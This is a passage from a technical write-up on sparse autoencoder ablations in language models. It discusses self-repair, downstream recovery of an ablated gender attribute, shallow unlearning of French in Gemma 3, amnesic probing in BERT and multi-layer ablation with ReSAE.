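Complete ablation lowers the log-odds by 1.5 in both cases, and the self-repair is 1.5 in both, so the amount of self-repair alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Yet these components no longer affect the choice of pronoun in the first case, while the model still uses gender in the second.

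Leakage can also occur with standing opposition. A counterweight's "own" term may include gender information from names or other cues, and ablating the latent doesn't remove it. Because this leak existed before the ablation, a researcher could find it by studying the intact model. A true backup would show up only after the ablation, so finding it would require a new search for important components in the edited model.

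The accounts also differ on what happens when a latent is only partly reduced or is pushed below zero. If opposition is proportional, halving a latent should have about half the effect of removing it, whereas a backup would make the effect depart from this proportion. Setting a latent to a negative value, as in SAEBench's unlearning test, should make the counterweights push the other way, which would weaken the edit at least until their response levels off.

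The evidence so far favours standing opposition as the explanation for compensation in a model's output. It bears less on attention copying or recomputation from names, which can restore an attribute even if no component changes how it responds to its inputs.

### Suppressing French without removing it

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports that ablating a single French-specific latent in Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, suppressed the model's French output. The model's comprehension of French remained intact, as did its performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers conclude that SAE edits bias a model's output without changing its knowledge.

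It isn't surprising that the knowledge of French survived, since the ablation doesn't alter the model's weights and the French words still enter at the first layer. The result is more useful as a warning against testing only the output, which could have led someone to conclude that the knowledge was gone.

However, a model could in principle understand a French sentence by representing what its words mean, without also representing that the sentence is French. A language probe trained on the ablated activations would directly test whether the language can still be read from them. The probe would probably succeed, because the words themselves identify the language.

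The contrast between output and comprehension could also arise because writing French is easier to disrupt. The model has to use the right language at every word, and one slip into English can cause the rest of the text to be in English too. It may still pass a comprehension test after more damage. The case for two separate mechanisms would be stronger if ablating some other latent harmed comprehension but not French output.

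After an ablation of gender, a model might stop writing "she" but still represent a nurse in the text as a woman. Shan and Mueller's edit to reduce stereotypes produced a similar gap between what the model wrote and what it represented.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports a similar gap in image classifiers that had supposedly unlearned one class. Several unlearning methods had reduced accuracy on that class to zero, but when the experimenters froze each network and trained a new linear output layer on all the original labels, the new layer could still recognise the class well. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) also found that target information can remain recoverable after a standard benchmark's SAE ablation.

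### Probing every later layer and position

The most direct test of whether later layers recover the attribute is to ablate at one layer, then train new probes at that layer and every later one, separately for each kind of token position. The researcher then compares each probe's score with the score at the same layer and kind of position in the unedited model, and with the score after ablating matched random latents.

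The AUCs below are invented. They come from an ablation at layer 12, applied either to the final token alone or to every token.

| Where the fresh probe reads | Unedited | Final token ablated | Every token ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name, layer 12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Final token, layer 12 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Final token, layer 13 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Final token, layer 20 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

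A probe on the final token at layer 12 scores 0.66 whether the edit covers only that token or every token, but the signal returns at different rates in later layers. When the edit covers only the final token, most of the signal returns within a single layer, which suggests that attention copies it from other tokens. The signal returns slowly when the edit covers every token. It probably comes from the name, where a newly trained probe still scores 0.84.

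Further runs can separate the routes. Replacing names and other gendered words in the text should reduce recomputation. Fixing the normalisation factors at their unedited values removes the effect of rescaling. To test for compensation, the researcher can fix a later component's output at its unedited value and see whether the attribute becomes harder to read, although that output may carry gender from the intact run. Trying several strengths of ablation would help to distinguish a component that always opposes the feature from a backup that becomes active when the feature is removed.

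No published study seems to have measured how later layers recover an attribute ablated with an SAE. The closest precedent is *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which used BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. The experimenters removed grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from one layer by deleting one set of probe directions after another. They then ran the rest of the model and trained new probes on all the later layers.

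When BERT's input included the word in question, later layers mostly recovered information about its part of speech after it had been removed. Removing this information at any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 percentage points. Removing it in the second half of the network lowered their accuracy by 17 to 46 points, perhaps because fewer layers were left to recover it.

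When the experimenters instead hid the word, so that BERT had to infer it from the context, removal at the second layer left probes at later layers scoring only 33% to 42%. Always guessing the most common part of speech would score about 32%. A plausible explanation is that later layers can recompute part of speech from the identity of a visible word, which nearly determines it. The removal may also have lowered the scores by damaging the representation, since it deletes many directions. Removing part of speech at the last layer took 240 of them.

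If the first explanation is right, later layers should easily recover gender from names. If an SAE ablation removes pronoun latents but the model can still tell "Alison" from "Robert", later layers can infer gender from the name.

The choice of ablation layer also matters. In every pretrained model that Jiang tested, probe scores for the variable peaked several layers after the point where deleting a single probe direction did the most damage. An ablation at the layer with the best probe score may therefore come after the model has already used the attribute. Jiang also warns that, for Pythia models, a common software setting returns the last layer's activations after the final normalisation but all the earlier ones without it, so the last point on a recovery curve would measure something different from the rest.

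### Ablating at many layers

One response to downstream recovery is to ablate at several layers, as SHIFT did with latents from many parts of Pythia. Later edits can remove what intermediate layers put back, but each edit also leaves some of the attribute behind.

Suppose each ablation removes 70% of the gender gap present at its layer, and the layers before the next ablation add 0.6 to it, drawing on names and other cues. The gap settles at about 0.26 just after each ablation and rises to 0.86 before the next. Adding more equally effective ablations doesn't bring it to zero, and nothing removes what the model adds after the last one.

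Training SAEs separately at each layer makes erasure harder, because the residual stream carries information forward and each SAE uses latents to represent the same information again. *ReSAE* is designed to avoid this duplication. It predicts each chosen layer's activation from the previous chosen layer, using a fitted linear map plus an offset, and trains the later SAE only on what the prediction misses. In principle this could help with erasure, because gender information restored by the intermediate layers would appear as new content for the later SAE to represent.

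Published results on removing unwanted cues are poor so far. The table gives spurious correlation removal (SCR) scores for Pythia-1.4B with SAEs at four layers. The experimenters ablated either n latents in total or n at each layer, and averaged the scores over several values of n.

| Active latents per token | Ordinary SAEs, n in total | Ordinary SAEs, n per layer | ReSAE, n in total | ReSAE, n per layer |
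|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.032 | −0.012 |
| 80 | 0.045 | 0.007 | 0.002 | −0.040 |
| 160 | 0.035 | −0.013 | −0.022 | −0.124 |
| 320 | 0.011 | −0.043 | −0.007 | −0.077 |

All scores are below 0.05, and a negative score means the classifier did worse on balanced data than before the ablation. Ablating n latents per layer was worse than ablating n in total in all eight comparisons.

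The evidence against multi-layer ablation is limited because ablating n latents per layer removes four times as many latents as ablating n at one layer. The damage could come from the number of latents rather than the number of layers, and the experiment has no single-layer ablation for comparison. A low SCR may also reflect shifted activations, as it did for SHIFT on Gemma.

In the same work, the experimenters also replaced the activations at several layers of Gemma-2-9B with SAE reconstructions, without ablating anything. When each of the new SAEs received activations from an unedited run, the language model's loss rose by 0.03 to 0.06. When each received activations already changed by the earlier replacements, the loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. Most of the damage with the new SAEs therefore came from errors building up across layers. Keeping the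 reconstruction error at each layer would avoid this damage, but would also pass any information the error holds about the attribute to later layers.

A researcher who ablates at several layers should probably choose the latents in order, from the earliest layer to the latest, because an earlier edit may change which latents carry gender in later layers. After each ablation, the researcher can rerun the model, train a new probe at the next chosen layer, and select latents from the edited activations. The final probes should go after the last edited layer, where the model can still rebuild the attribute and no further ablation will remove it.
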